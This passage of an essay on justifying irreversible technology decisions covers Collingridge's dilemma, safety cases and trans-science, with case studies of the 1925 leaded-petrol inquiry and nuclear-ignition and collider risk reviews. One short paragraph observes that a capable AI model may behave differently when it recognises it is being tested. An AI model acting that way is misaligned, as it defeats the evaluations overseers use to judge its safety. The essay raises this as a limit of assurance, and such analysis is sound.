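# Human Deliberation and Technical Assurance in Irreversible Technology Decisions

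## Irreversible decisions, late harms and two ways to justify going ahead

An irreversible decision is one that nobody can undo, or that takes far more time, money or effort to undo than to make. Decisions about technology are often irreversible. Governments and companies have had to decide whether to put a toxic additive in petrol, dam a canyon, bury radioactive waste or release AI systems whose files anyone can copy. Such decisions are harder when the harm is latent, meaning that people can detect it only long after the decision that caused it.

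People justify such a step in two main ways. Engineers rely on technical assurance, which is evidence and argument that a system has a stated safety property, drawn from calculation, testing, proof or inspection. Courts, parliaments and company boards rely on deliberation, in which people jointly weigh reasons and evidence before a decision and have the power to say no. Much of the argument over new technologies, including advanced AI, is about how far either method can replace the other.

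### Irreversibility and latent harm

Irreversibility is a matter of degree, and its causes may be physical, economic or political. Cane toads are a physical example. Queensland's sugar industry released them in 1935 to eat beetles, they spread across northern Australia, and no known method will remove them. The obstacle is economic when a city has rehoused its tenants in prefabricated tower blocks, because it can demolish the towers but must then pay for the housing a second time. Political obstacles are harder to see in financial accounts. If a town depends on an asbestos mine, a ban on asbestos takes away its residents' wages, and they can vote against politicians who support the ban.

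Asbestos is also a standard example of latent harm. Miners and factory workers breathed the dust for years and felt well, and the cancers appeared decades later. The average length of such a delay can be misleading. Schneiderman's *Safe Dose?* (1974) reports a calculation that Mitchell Gail, his colleague at the US National Cancer Institute, made from data on smoking and lung cancer among American veterans. If lung cancer were the only cause of death, it would appear after about 320 years on average. But individual cases vary so widely around that average that many appear within an ordinary lifetime. A regulator therefore needs to know when the first small fraction of the population will fall ill.

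Trial and error works when mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct. People can still learn something when a harm is only irreversible or only delayed. Engineers can't undo a bridge collapse, but they know the same day that something was wrong and can build the next bridge differently. A delayed harm is also tolerable if it is easy to remedy. Trial and error fails when a harm is both delayed and irreversible, because users mistake the early absence of harm for success and expand their use, and by the time the harm appears they have no practical way to undo it.

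Growth in a product's use makes the problem of late harm worse. Suppose that use doubles every two years and the harm takes twenty years to appear. When the first users fall ill, use will have grown about a thousandfold (2<sup>10</sup>), and nearly all the people who have used the product will not yet show the harm. A ban at that point would protect future users but would not help people who had already used the product.

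### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, gave the problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge called this later condition entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that it happens because people and institutions adjust their behaviour around the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it form and obstruct control.

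To keep technology controllable, Collingridge proposed that decision-makers prefer options with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be mistaken. In his case studies, which included high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, the warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. On Genus and Stirling's reading, he even held that society should avoid decisions it cannot take in small steps.

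This is good advice for power stations, but it is less clear that it helps with latent harm. People learn from small steps only if the result of one arrives before they take the next, and if a harm takes twenty years to appear, they could take twenty cautious annual steps before seeing the first result. Some decisions also have no small version, so waiting may be the only way to learn more without taking the whole step. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the gain from postponing an irreversible step when information that could change the choice may arrive in the meantime. Genus and Stirling find a different gap in Collingridge's account. He wanted affected people to have a share in decisions, but he never explained how to identify them in advance or give them influence against more powerful parties.

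### Technical assurance and the safety case

In the simplest forms of assurance, an engineer calculates the load at which a beam will fail, or tests a sample of beams until they break. Proof is more demanding, because it requires a mathematician or a computer program to show that a design meets its specification in every state that the model of the system allows. The specification is the statement of what the system must and must not do.

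These forms differ in strength. *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS safety guidance, ranks the arguments that can link evidence to a claim. Deterministic arguments, such as a formal proof or a measurement that anyone can repeat, rank highest, followed by statistical estimates with a confidence level, independent review, and finally indirect grounds such as the competence of the staff or the process they followed. The ranking does not assess whether the claim itself is relevant, so a sound proof of an irrelevant claim would still rank highest.

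A safety case brings such material together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British defence standard quoted in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) likewise limits the argument to "a given application in a given environment", so a case made for one setting does not apply to another without fresh argument. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), safety cases are now widespread in rail, cars, nuclear power, aviation, medicine, oil and gas, and defence. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, most commonly in the Goal Structuring Notation, which shows how evidence supports smaller claims and how these support the main claim.

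To argue that a train's brakes are acceptably safe on a particular line, engineers split the claim into smaller ones, such as that the train stops within the signalling distance on wet rails and that one failed valve does not disable the brakes. They support the wet-rail claim with records of test runs and the valve claim with an analysis of the circuit. They must also give a reason why each piece of evidence supports its claim. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose model of argument *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* reproduces, called this reason the warrant. For the wet-rail claim, the warrant is that the test rails were as slippery as the line will ever be, and a reviewer who knows the line in November, when leaves cover it, may well dispute that. The test results need a warrant to form an argument, and even then the argument is inductive, so new facts can overturn a conclusion that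 the evidence once supported.

AI developers look for evidence of alignment, meaning that a model pursues what its developers or users intend. They test how the model behaves, try to provoke misconduct and examine its internal workings, but a capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

### Deliberation and its forms

Deliberating bodies differ in who sits on them and what they can refuse. On an expert panel, specialists judge evidence, usually to advise someone else. Lay panels, such as citizens' juries and consensus conferences, give ordinary people time, briefing papers and witnesses. A company board can stop a project but owes its duties mainly to the company. A legislature can bind everyone in its territory, and its members must face voters, who may have other issues in mind.

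Courts mostly get involved after the event, and they have particular trouble with latent harm. In *Science and Its Limits*, the American physicist Alvin Weinberg compared two cases. If his car hits a pedestrian, nobody disputes that the car caused the injury, and the court decides whether he was at fault. If someone alleges that lead from his exhaust caused an illness, causation itself is in dispute.

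Deliberation differs from consultation in that participants have the power to say no. Genus and Stirling report the criticism that public engagement exercises have stayed at the margins of innovation policy, while the key commitments come earlier and elsewhere. Collingridge wanted interest groups to share power and each hold a veto. This would protect minorities from having a risk forced on them, but it would also let any one group block a useful technology.

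In practice the two methods mix. The Ministry of Defence's ranking counts independent review as a grade of evidence, and a legislature can hardly debate a reactor without technical calculations. Judgement also enters assurance before review, when experiments are designed. Schneiderman observed that a biologist who believes in a threshold, a dose below which a substance causes no cancer, is extremely likely to design experiments, consciously or not, whose data point to one. The statistician who analyses those data inherits that belief.

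### Three questions, and the limits of science

Anyone judging a justification for an irreversible step can ask whether the system does what was claimed, whether the claim covers the harm that matters, and who may accept the residual risk (the risk that remains after all the assurance work). Weinberg's work gives reasons to doubt that the first two questions belong to scientists and only the third to politics.

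*Science and trans-science* (Weinberg, 1972) gave the name trans-science to questions that "can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by ..." (quoted in *Saving Science*, Sarewitz, 2016). Weinberg ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory and campaigned for nuclear energy, so he had no wish to belittle technical evidence. One of his examples was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. To check the designers' claims by measuring it directly, someone would have to build perhaps 1,000 reactors and run them for 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate the chance in other ways, but the estimate then depends on their having thought of every important way a reactor could fail.

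Another example concerned mice. Weinberg pointed out that an experiment to detect the effect of a very low dose of radiation on their mutation rate would need billions of animals. A rough calculation shows why. Put *n* mice in an exposed group and *n* in an unexposed one. Let *p* be the natural frequency of a mutation and *d* the proportional increase that the dose causes. The exposed group should then contain about *npd* extra mutants, while chance alone makes the difference between the groups vary by about √(2*np*). For the effect to stand out, the extra mutants should number at least twice the chance variation, which requires

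*n* ≥ 8 / (*pd*²).

Weinberg later gave about 100 rads as the radiation dose that doubles the mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to dose, half a rad raises the rate by 0.5 per cent. For a mutation that occurs naturally in one mouse in 10,000 (a figure chosen here for illustration), the formula gives 3.2 billion mice in each group, and halving the dose quadruples the number. The experiment is physically possible, but nobody will ever do it.

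The usual way around this problem is to study high doses and extend the curve down to low ones. Schneiderman described how a committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration compared three common statistical models of how response depends on dose, and found them nearly identical over a 256-fold range of doses. Below that range the models diverge, so they give different doses for a one-in-a-million risk. Researchers cannot use data from the observable range to tell which model is right, and most people's exposure is at the low end.

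Human data also left the safety of low doses uncertain. In a study of retired American asbestos workers, the three lowest dose groups together had a respiratory cancer death rate 1.67 times the normal one. Because these groups were small, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 2.75. A manufacturer and a worker could both cite this result accurately, the first as showing no significant excess and the second as compatible with nearly three times the normal rate. Schneiderman concluded that the statistical problem of establishing a "safe" dose was effectively unsolvable and belonged to trans-science.

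Deciding which harms matter is also difficult because it involves values from the start. Schneiderman mentions a British government estimate that if smokers cut down, the economy would gain until some time in the 1980s or 1990s and then lose, because people who would have died of smoking would live to draw pensions. The calculation may well have been correct, but it is a grotesque measure of harm. He used it to show what a hasty cost-benefit analysis can produce.

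Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to mark "where science ends and trans-science begins", though he admitted that experts often disagree about how far their own expertise extends. Sarewitz argues that scientists have mostly kept researching trans-scientific questions instead, as if one more study would settle them. This is probably too harsh as a general verdict, because better instruments and theories sometimes make such a question answerable. But an official with a deadline cannot wait for them. Weinberg called this the regulator's dilemma: the law requires a decision on, say, the cancers caused by radiation at a tenth of the background level, and science can hardly help. Whoever decides is therefore accepting a risk on other people's behalf, and needs the authority to do that as well as data.

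### The two errors

A decision-maker can go wrong by going ahead with something harmful or by stopping something that would have been safe and useful. Both errors can be irreversible. For example, regulators can approve a drug that kills patients, or hold back a drug that works while patients who need it die.

Wrongly going ahead and wrongly stopping leave different evidence. Going ahead wrongly produces victims, even if late, but nobody can name the patients whom an abandoned medicine would have saved. A correct decision to stop is just as hard to prove right. *Regulating Genetic Engineering*, a reply in Issues in Science and Technology to defenders of genetically engineered crops, gives the example of BSE, the cattle disease that spread to people through infected beef. It estimates that eradicating the pathogen early would have cost £20 million and saved a thousand times as much, but that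 this would never have been proved. On those figures, the spending made sense at any probability of disaster above one in a thousand. The example comes from one side of a dispute, and it leaves out equally expensive precautions that would have prevented nothing.

Institutions also tend to focus on the errors for which others will blame them. Collingridge found this among electricity planners, in what Genus and Stirling describe as his "hedging circle". The planners assumed high growth in demand as a precaution and built large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, so demand grew as the planners had assumed. Because the planners saw a mistake as a failure to supply enough electricity, another large station always looked cheaper to them than energy efficiency or a more decentralised system.

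## Leaded petrol in 1925: a safety inquiry too short to see the harm

Researchers at General Motors discovered in December 1921 that tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stops petrol engines from knocking. Petrol containing it went on sale in the United States in February 1923, and American motorists burned it for about sixty years. The US government held a serious inquiry near the start. Seven medical and scientific experts studied 252 men and reported in January 1926 that they saw no good grounds for a ban. They worked carefully and were frank about the limits of their evidence, but they had only seven months, the men had been using the fuel for about two years, and the harm took decades to show.

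### From the first sale to the suspension

An engine gets more work out of petrol if it compresses the fuel-air mixture harder before the spark. Ordinary petrol then burns too violently, which drivers hear as a knock. Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, described the search for a cure in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925). His team needed about 3 per cent of iodine in the fuel, or 2 per cent of aniline, and could not get enough of either. Tetraethyl lead worked at about a thirteenth of 1 per cent and cost about a penny per gallon of petrol.

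*Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that before leaded petrol first went on sale, scientists at Yale, Harvard and MIT wrote to the company about the danger, and the Public Health Service asked whether the additive might be a serious menace to health. Thomas Midgley, who led the work under Kettering, replied that the company had given the problem serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

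Workers who made the additive were the first to die. The concentrated liquid enters the body through the skin and lungs and can cause violent insanity. Five men died within a week in October 1924 after working at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey, and others had already died at plants in Ohio and New Jersey. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. By the following May, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had seen counts of 11 to 15 deaths. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, a joint venture of General Motors and Standard Oil, suspended sales on 5 May 1925. By then the trade had distributed about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol, according to the inquiry's printed report, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926).

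These deaths made the product notorious, but they did not settle whether its exhaust was dangerous. A company can control a poison inside a factory, but once the fuel burns, the lead leaves the car as fine dust that anyone nearby can breathe in. Joseph Aub, who studied lead poisoning at Harvard, calculated that treating all American petrol would scatter 50,000 tons of lead over the country every year. Lead accumulates in the body, mostly in the bones, so he worried less about acute symptoms than about how much lead people retained.

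### The conference of 20 May 1925

Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, the head of the Public Health Service, invited industry, scientists, health officials and trade unions to Washington. He told them at the start that no federal law gave him jurisdiction over the additive, even if it proved harmful. He could investigate and inform the public, but any regulation would have to come from states and cities. Henderson pointed out that the federal government already had the power to regulate food.

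Kettering argued that the additive was needed. He said that cars turned only about 5 per cent of the energy in petrol into work, that Americans would burn 12 billion gallons that year, and that engines with higher compression could be at least 50 per cent more efficient. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that the company could not in conscience give it up merely because of fears. He could also point to a naval officer who had flown for ten hours with the exhaust blowing over his face and felt no ill effects, and to health officials in Ohio who had looked for sick filling-station workers and found none.

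Henderson did not think the lack of reported cases meant much, because he expected 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors to miss a mild case of poisoning from inhaled lead. In Danbury, Connecticut, he said, doctors had failed to recognise mercury poisoning in hatters whose hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water.

Henderson also estimated the dose. He and a colleague had measured carbon monoxide in New York's streets at about one part in 10,000, and he calculated that exhaust would contain a little over a milligram of lead per litre of carbon monoxide. Someone who breathed 4,000 to 5,000 litres of street air in ten hours would take in nearly half a litre of carbon monoxide and about half a milligram of lead. One authority put the daily dose that would almost certainly cause poisoning at one milligram. Henderson admitted that the amount inhaled would be lower if some lead stayed in the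 silencer.

Henderson's most accurate prediction was that poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that leaded petrol would be almost universal before the public and the government noticed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) quotes this from a speech he gave the month before. Collingridge described the same problem fifty-five years later, and it is now known as Collingridge's dilemma.

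Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and authority on industrial poisons, knew of no lead trade that was entirely safe even inside a factory, so she doubted that anyone could enforce precautions across a whole country. She asked the chemists to find a substitute. She said that during the war Britain had replaced a poisonous varnish for fighter planes after twelve deaths, even though it badly needed the planes.

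The industry's argument that leaded petrol was necessary depended on its claim that nothing else would work. Kovarik shows from company papers that General Motors had studied alcohol and benzol (crude benzene) as anti-knock fuels for years, and Kettering mentioned that alcohols and related fuels prevented the knock. A substitute might have cost more or caused harm of its own, since benzene causes cancer, but the conference never compared the options. The New York *World* reported that the organisers had planned to hear from inventors of rival additives but decided at the last minute that the subject was outside the conference's scope.

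### Kehoe's rule and the people who produced the data

Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician who supervised the health of workers at the Dayton plant, told the conference that if anyone showed leaded petrol was an actual hazard, the company would stop distributing it "from that moment". Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a valuable material "on the basis of opinions". Aub, by contrast, wanted someone to prove first that the exhaust lead was not poisonous.

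Kehoe's rule suits a fast-acting poison, but with a cumulative one, the proof it demands comes only after a population has absorbed the poison for years. Aub's rule has a problem too, because proving that a lifetime's exposure is harmless would take at least a lifetime. David Edsall, dean of Harvard's school of public health, took a position between them. He thought the evidence already showed a hazard of unknown size, and that continuing would be safe only after a careful and prolonged study of its size.

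Under Kehoe's rule, a great deal depended on who did the research. The Public Health Service had no money for it, so the US Bureau of Mines tested animals in exhaust fumes under an agreement with General Motors. Kovarik reports that this agreement gave the company control over the results and the timing of their release. Hamilton and other critics objected that the bureau had ventilated the cages well and let no lead dust build up. Henderson told the conference that the company had asked him to investigate in 1922. He and other scientists had wanted a free hand, and the company had dropped the idea.

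Kehoe later served at the same time as a professor at the University of Cincinnati, director of the Kettering Laboratory and medical director of the Ethyl Corporation. For about forty years, he and his colleagues did most of the American research on lead and health, and the industry paid for it. Even if every measurement was accurate, this funding let the industry choose which questions researchers studied. That mattered because Kehoe's rule treated a harm as absent if nobody had studied it.

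Kehoe's own data gave reason for concern, because he had found lead in the excreta of every man he had tested so far, including men from Columbus, Ohio, where leaded petrol had never been on sale. Aub replied that his group found no lead in normal people. Edsall suspected a technical error or some overlooked exposure, and one of Henderson's colleagues blamed leaded petrol. Kehoe later concluded that lead in the human body was natural. Nobody settled the question for another forty years.

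The conference ended by debating a resolution to set up an expert committee. Two New York health experts had drafted it, including a clause that called for distribution to stop until the committee reported. A Pennsylvania official moved to delete the clause, asking where the clinical data would come from if nobody sold the fuel. The drafters answered that researchers could get the fuel without it being sold to the public. In the final text, the conference only endorsed "as wise" the company's own decision to suspend sales, so the halt remained voluntary.

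### What the committee measured

The Surgeon General's committee (1926), chaired by the Johns Hopkins physiologist William Howell, first met in June 1925 and was to report by the following January if possible. Its members were not all allies of the industry. They included Edsall and Reid Hunt of Harvard, and Hunt had privately warned General Motors about the additive. The committee sent a Public Health Service doctor, J. P. Leake, to Dayton and Cincinnati, where some drivers had used leaded petrol since 1923 and still had stocks of the additive. His team examined five groups of men that autumn.

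| Group | Men | Share excreting more than 0.3 mg of lead per gram of ash |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using unleaded petrol | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | 2% |
| Garage and fuel workers, unleaded petrol | 21 | 6% |
| Garage and fuel workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 15% |
| Factory workers exposed to heavy lead dust | 61 | over 80% |

The team included the factory workers to check its methods, because a test that missed lead poisoning in them would have been useless. One doctor recorded each man's work history and gave him a random number, so that the other examiners did not know who had used leaded petrol. Besides giving each man a full medical examination, the team measured the lead in his faeces and checked his blood for "stippled" red cells, whose spots can be a sign of lead. It also tested the strength of his forearm muscles, which lead can weaken, but this test proved no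 help.

Leaded petrol made no visible difference among the drivers. Garage workers who handled it excreted more lead and had more stippled cells than those who did not, and the effect was greater in men with greater exposure. The doctors found definite lead poisoning in the factory workers, but not in the drivers or garage workers who used leaded petrol. The committee had evidence that lead was starting to accumulate in some of the men, but it judged the effect slight. It saw "at present no good grounds" for prohibition, provided that proper regulations controlled distribution and use.

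### Why the study could not find the harm

Only 134 of the men had driven with leaded petrol or handled it. If each had a probability *p* of developing recognisable poisoning during the period, the chance of finding no case among them was

(1 − *p*)<sup>134</sup>.

The study had a 26 per cent chance of missing an illness that struck one man in a hundred, and an 87 per cent chance of missing one that struck one in a thousand. At the lower rate, a country of over 100 million people would have more than 100,000 cases. A larger sample would have reduced the chance of missing such an illness, but it would not have made the period of exposure any longer. The median exposure was about two years, and the committee noted that its negative result held only for that period.

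The doctors also examined only adult men, although children later proved to be the most vulnerable group. They looked for the recognised signs of lead poisoning and did not test for a small loss of learning ability.

The comparison could show whether driving a leaded car was worse than driving an unleaded one, but it could not reveal harm from lead in Dayton's street air, because both groups of drivers worked in the city and breathed the same air. The committee found lead in the drivers who used unleaded petrol and called its source undetermined. It found similar amounts in laboratory staff in Washington, which suggests that Dayton's traffic was not the main source in 1925.

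Leaded petrol was still rare during the inquiry. Americans used about 700,000 pounds of the additive in 1924, compared with 510 million pounds in 1956. The committee had to judge the effect on city air from an estimate of 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, which Hunt called very tentative. He based it on a test in the Ethyl company's laboratory in which 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. By the early 1970s, levels above 2 micrograms were common in American cities. Growth in traffic explains some of that hundredfold difference, but Kovarik also points out that an engine cannot keep storing lead indefinitely.

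### What became of the committee's advice

The members knew most of this and wrote that widespread use might create conditions "very different from those studied by us", and that even slight storage of lead might in time cause poisoning or less obvious chronic disease. They said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

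The investigation lapsed. Sales resumed in 1926, and the president of the Ethyl company promised to follow the proposed regulations voluntarily. No state adopted them. The committee had taken its limit of about 3 cubic centimetres of additive per gallon from commercial practice, not from health research.

In 1958 the Ethyl company asked to raise the limit to 4 cubic centimetres, and the Surgeon General appointed a new committee. In the U.S. Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959), the committee called it "regrettable" that nobody had carried out the studies urged in 1926, since a baseline of lead in people's bodies would have allowed a more objective decision. The members said that a lack of medical data made a conclusive answer impossible, and that some authorities thought people were already close to the tolerable limit.

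They nevertheless accepted the increase, reasoning that the available data did not indicate a significantly greater hazard. They asked the companies to raise the amount gradually and called for new studies. But the research recommended thirty-three years earlier had not been done, and the lack of evidence still counted in favour of going ahead. Kehoe attended the first day as medical consultant to the Ethyl company.

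### Patterson's measurements and the reversal

The challenge to Kehoe came from outside medicine. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead in meteorites to find the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, the water, his clothes and his hair kept contaminating his samples. Once he had a laboratory clean enough to keep it out, he realised that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural background. In 1965 he reported that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead.

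Patterson's work also explained the puzzle from 1925 of why Kehoe had found lead in everyone, including his control group. Industrial societies had contaminated everyone with lead from petrol, paint and other products, so the control group had been exposed too. Lead was normal only in the sense that it was common. Kehoe, who reviewed the 1965 paper for the journal, called Patterson woefully ignorant but supported publication so that others could demolish his conclusions. Patterson then lost research funding and nearly lost his job.

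The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded in 1970, had the legal power that Cumming had lacked. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead from Gasoline*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) recall drafting its health-based rule on leaded petrol as young employees whom many colleagues expected to fail. They thought Patterson was probably right but did not rely on his results, which did not show how much the lead in petrol added to the lead in people's bodies. Their first proposal, in 1972, used a statistical relation between lead in air and lead in blood, which critics attacked for leaving out other sources of lead. The final rule, in December 1973, relied instead on evidence about children who swallowed contaminated dirt and dust near busy roads. It aimed to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65 per cent by 1980.

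The lead industry sued. Three judges set the EPA's rule aside in January 1975, but the full appeals court upheld it in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* in March 1976. The agency had argued that the Clean Air Act let it protect the public from widespread exposure without irrefutable evidence of harm. After the decision, Kehoe's rule no longer governed leaded petrol in the United States.

Besides the health evidence, there was a practical reason for the change: lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers needed to meet limits on other pollutants. A separate EPA rule therefore required unleaded petrol for new cars. That rule alone would eventually have removed most of the lead as old cars wore out, but the health rule made it happen sooner. The industry had warned that as many as 50 refineries might close, but by Bridbord and Hanson's account, only one small, old refinery did. Leaded petrol left the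 American market around 1986, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for road vehicles, stopped in 2021.

The best-documented measure of the damage is the fall in children's blood lead. In national surveys of American children aged one to five, the share with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98 per cent between 1976–1980 and 1999–2002. Virtually all American children had been above that level before the phase-out. Reductions in lead from paint and food also contributed, so petrol's exact share is uncertain, but the early decline closely followed the fall in petrol lead, and studies on six continents found the same pattern. These figures measure exposure, not illness. The link to injury comes from other research, such as Herbert Needleman's 1979 study, in which schoolchildren with more lead in their milk teeth did worse in the classroom. Such effects had been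 hard to find earlier because hardly any children had low enough lead levels to serve as a comparison.

The phase-out did not remove the lead that had already settled in the soil. Mielke and his colleagues found far more lead in the soil of city centres than in outlying districts, and higher blood lead in children where the local soil contained more. In New Orleans, lead levels in both soil and children's blood fell after Hurricane Katrina covered much of the city with cleaner sediment.

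### What failed in 1925

The tests supported the claim that men like these showed no recognisable poisoning after about two years. That claim was probably true. The mistake was using it to justify exposing everyone, including children, for as long as the product sold. A safety case would have had to justify applying the results from the men in Dayton to the whole country, and the committee had written down several reasons why they might not apply.

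The deliberation failed for different reasons. The conference heard the right objections, some from people who then served on the committee, but its members could not enforce a halt and did not examine the alternatives. The committee's approval also had no expiry date. The committee recommended further research but gave no one the duty or the money to do it, and sales could continue whether or not the research took place. If permission to sell had lapsed after, say, five years without new independent data, the companies would have had a strong reason to want the research done. Scientists in 1926 could not yet measure traces of lead well enough to do the work Patterson did later, but they could have kept testing garage workers and begun testing children. The committee itself thought its methods were exact enough to follow the outcome.

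## Could an experiment destroy the world? Nuclear tests and particle colliders

On at least two occasions, physicists have had to judge whether an experiment could destroy the Earth. During the Second World War, some of the atomic bomb's designers feared that it would set fire to the atmosphere. From 1999, critics of particle colliders feared that they would create an object that consumed the planet. Unlike the slow harm from leaded petrol, a burning atmosphere would have been obvious at once. But nobody could run a trial, because the first failure would have left no one to learn from it, so the case for going ahead had to rest on calculation and comparisons with events in nature.

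### Setting fire to the air

In 1942, about eight physicists were in Berkeley working on the theory of the atomic bomb when Edward Teller asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the neighbouring nitrogen fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled the episode in a 1991 interview with Horgan, printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer reported the concern to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely". Los Alamos later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski to study more fully.

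The first bomb exploded in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up their argument as Los Alamos report LA-602 thirteen months later, so the report may differ from the analysis the physicists had before the test.

The three authors compared two rates in a region of very hot air. Fusion releases energy, which heats the nuclei nearby. The nuclei pass some of it to the electrons around them, and the electrons radiate it away through the transparent air. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it. They therefore calculated a safety factor:

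safety factor = energy lost to radiation per second ÷ energy gained from fusion per second.

As long as this ratio stays above 1, the hot region cools and the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" deliberately overestimated the danger. It assumed that nuclei meeting with enough energy would always react, and that each reaction would release as much energy as the most energetic of the likely reactions. Even under these assumptions, the air would lose energy faster than fusion produced it at every temperature. But the margin shrank as the air got hotter, and just above 100 billion degrees the safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy produced, fell to about 1.6.

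A safety factor of 1.6 is smaller than the one required for a crane hook, but it applied to air at a temperature that no bomb could have produced. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimated that a self-sustaining reaction would need a hot sphere with a radius of about 57 metres. By its figures, heating the sphere would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb material, while the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In so large a sphere, the escaping radiation would also collide with electrons and carry off extra energy, which the figure of 1.6 left out. The paper still acknowledged that the air might burn in some less simple way than it had modelled, and it urged further work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support.

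In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bethe (1946) used realistic temperatures to assess whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the surrounding air or water. He estimated that the air or water would reach about a million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Stars contain the same elements as air and water. If the nuclei of any of these elements reacted readily at such temperatures, stars would have used them up or would release far more energy. Even inside a star, protons would take several million years to consume the carbon. Stars can keep burning at this rate because their heat escapes very slowly, whereas a small pocket of hot water would cool almost at once.

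Bethe admitted that estimates of the temperature inside stars also came from theory, so he treated them as supporting evidence for his calculations. He also limited his conclusion to bombs already built or "conceived on paper", and wrote that any improved bomb would need a new assessment before it was tested.

### Compton's odds and the Castle Bravo test

The best-known number in this story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck. In 1959 she reported in *American Weekly* that Compton had decided to stop the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) gives this version. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, a chance nine times smaller.

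It is hard to see how anyone could have calculated either figure. As Kent points out, LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe and no results from which a reader could derive one. Its safety factor measures how far losses exceed gains if the model is right, but not how likely the model is to be wrong.

Bethe rejected the number, but his explanations varied. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he seems never to have corrected Buck's account, even though it made him look willing to gamble with the human race. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had never seen his or Konopinski's calculations. If so, Compton, whom Oppenheimer had alarmed, never got an answer he could check.

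If Compton did use this threshold, he used it on behalf of about 2.3 billion people, nearly all of whom had never heard of the project. A three-in-a-million chance of killing them all works out to about 7,000 deaths on average.

Eight years after LA-602, bomb designers at the same laboratory expected the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. Their model had left out a reaction of lithium-7, one of the forms of lithium in the fuel. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) states that lithium-7 contributed most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

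The Castle Bravo explosion was two to four times as powerful as predicted. A comparable error in the nitrogen calculation would have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6, but not the margin of many powers of ten that Bethe found at realistic temperatures. The test shows that expert physicists can omit the most important reaction from a model even when they know the stakes are high, but it does not show that the atmosphere was ever in danger.

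### The Moon as evidence

A particle collider accelerates particles in opposite directions and makes them collide. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, does this with gold nuclei. In 1999, after members of the public expressed concern, the laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to examine whether it could cause a catastrophe. They published their findings in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999).

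They considered a black hole, a collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy, and a "strangelet". A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. If it were stable and negatively charged, it might attract and absorb nuclei until it had converted the whole Earth. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes a fear that this could take many years, so even a collider disaster might go unnoticed for a time.

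Busza and colleagues thought that theory alone excluded the danger. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough to do harm, a collider to be able to make them, and the lumps to be negatively charged. Experts considered each condition unlikely. But the theory could not perfectly predict the behavior of such complex matter, so the reviewers also looked for evidence in nature.

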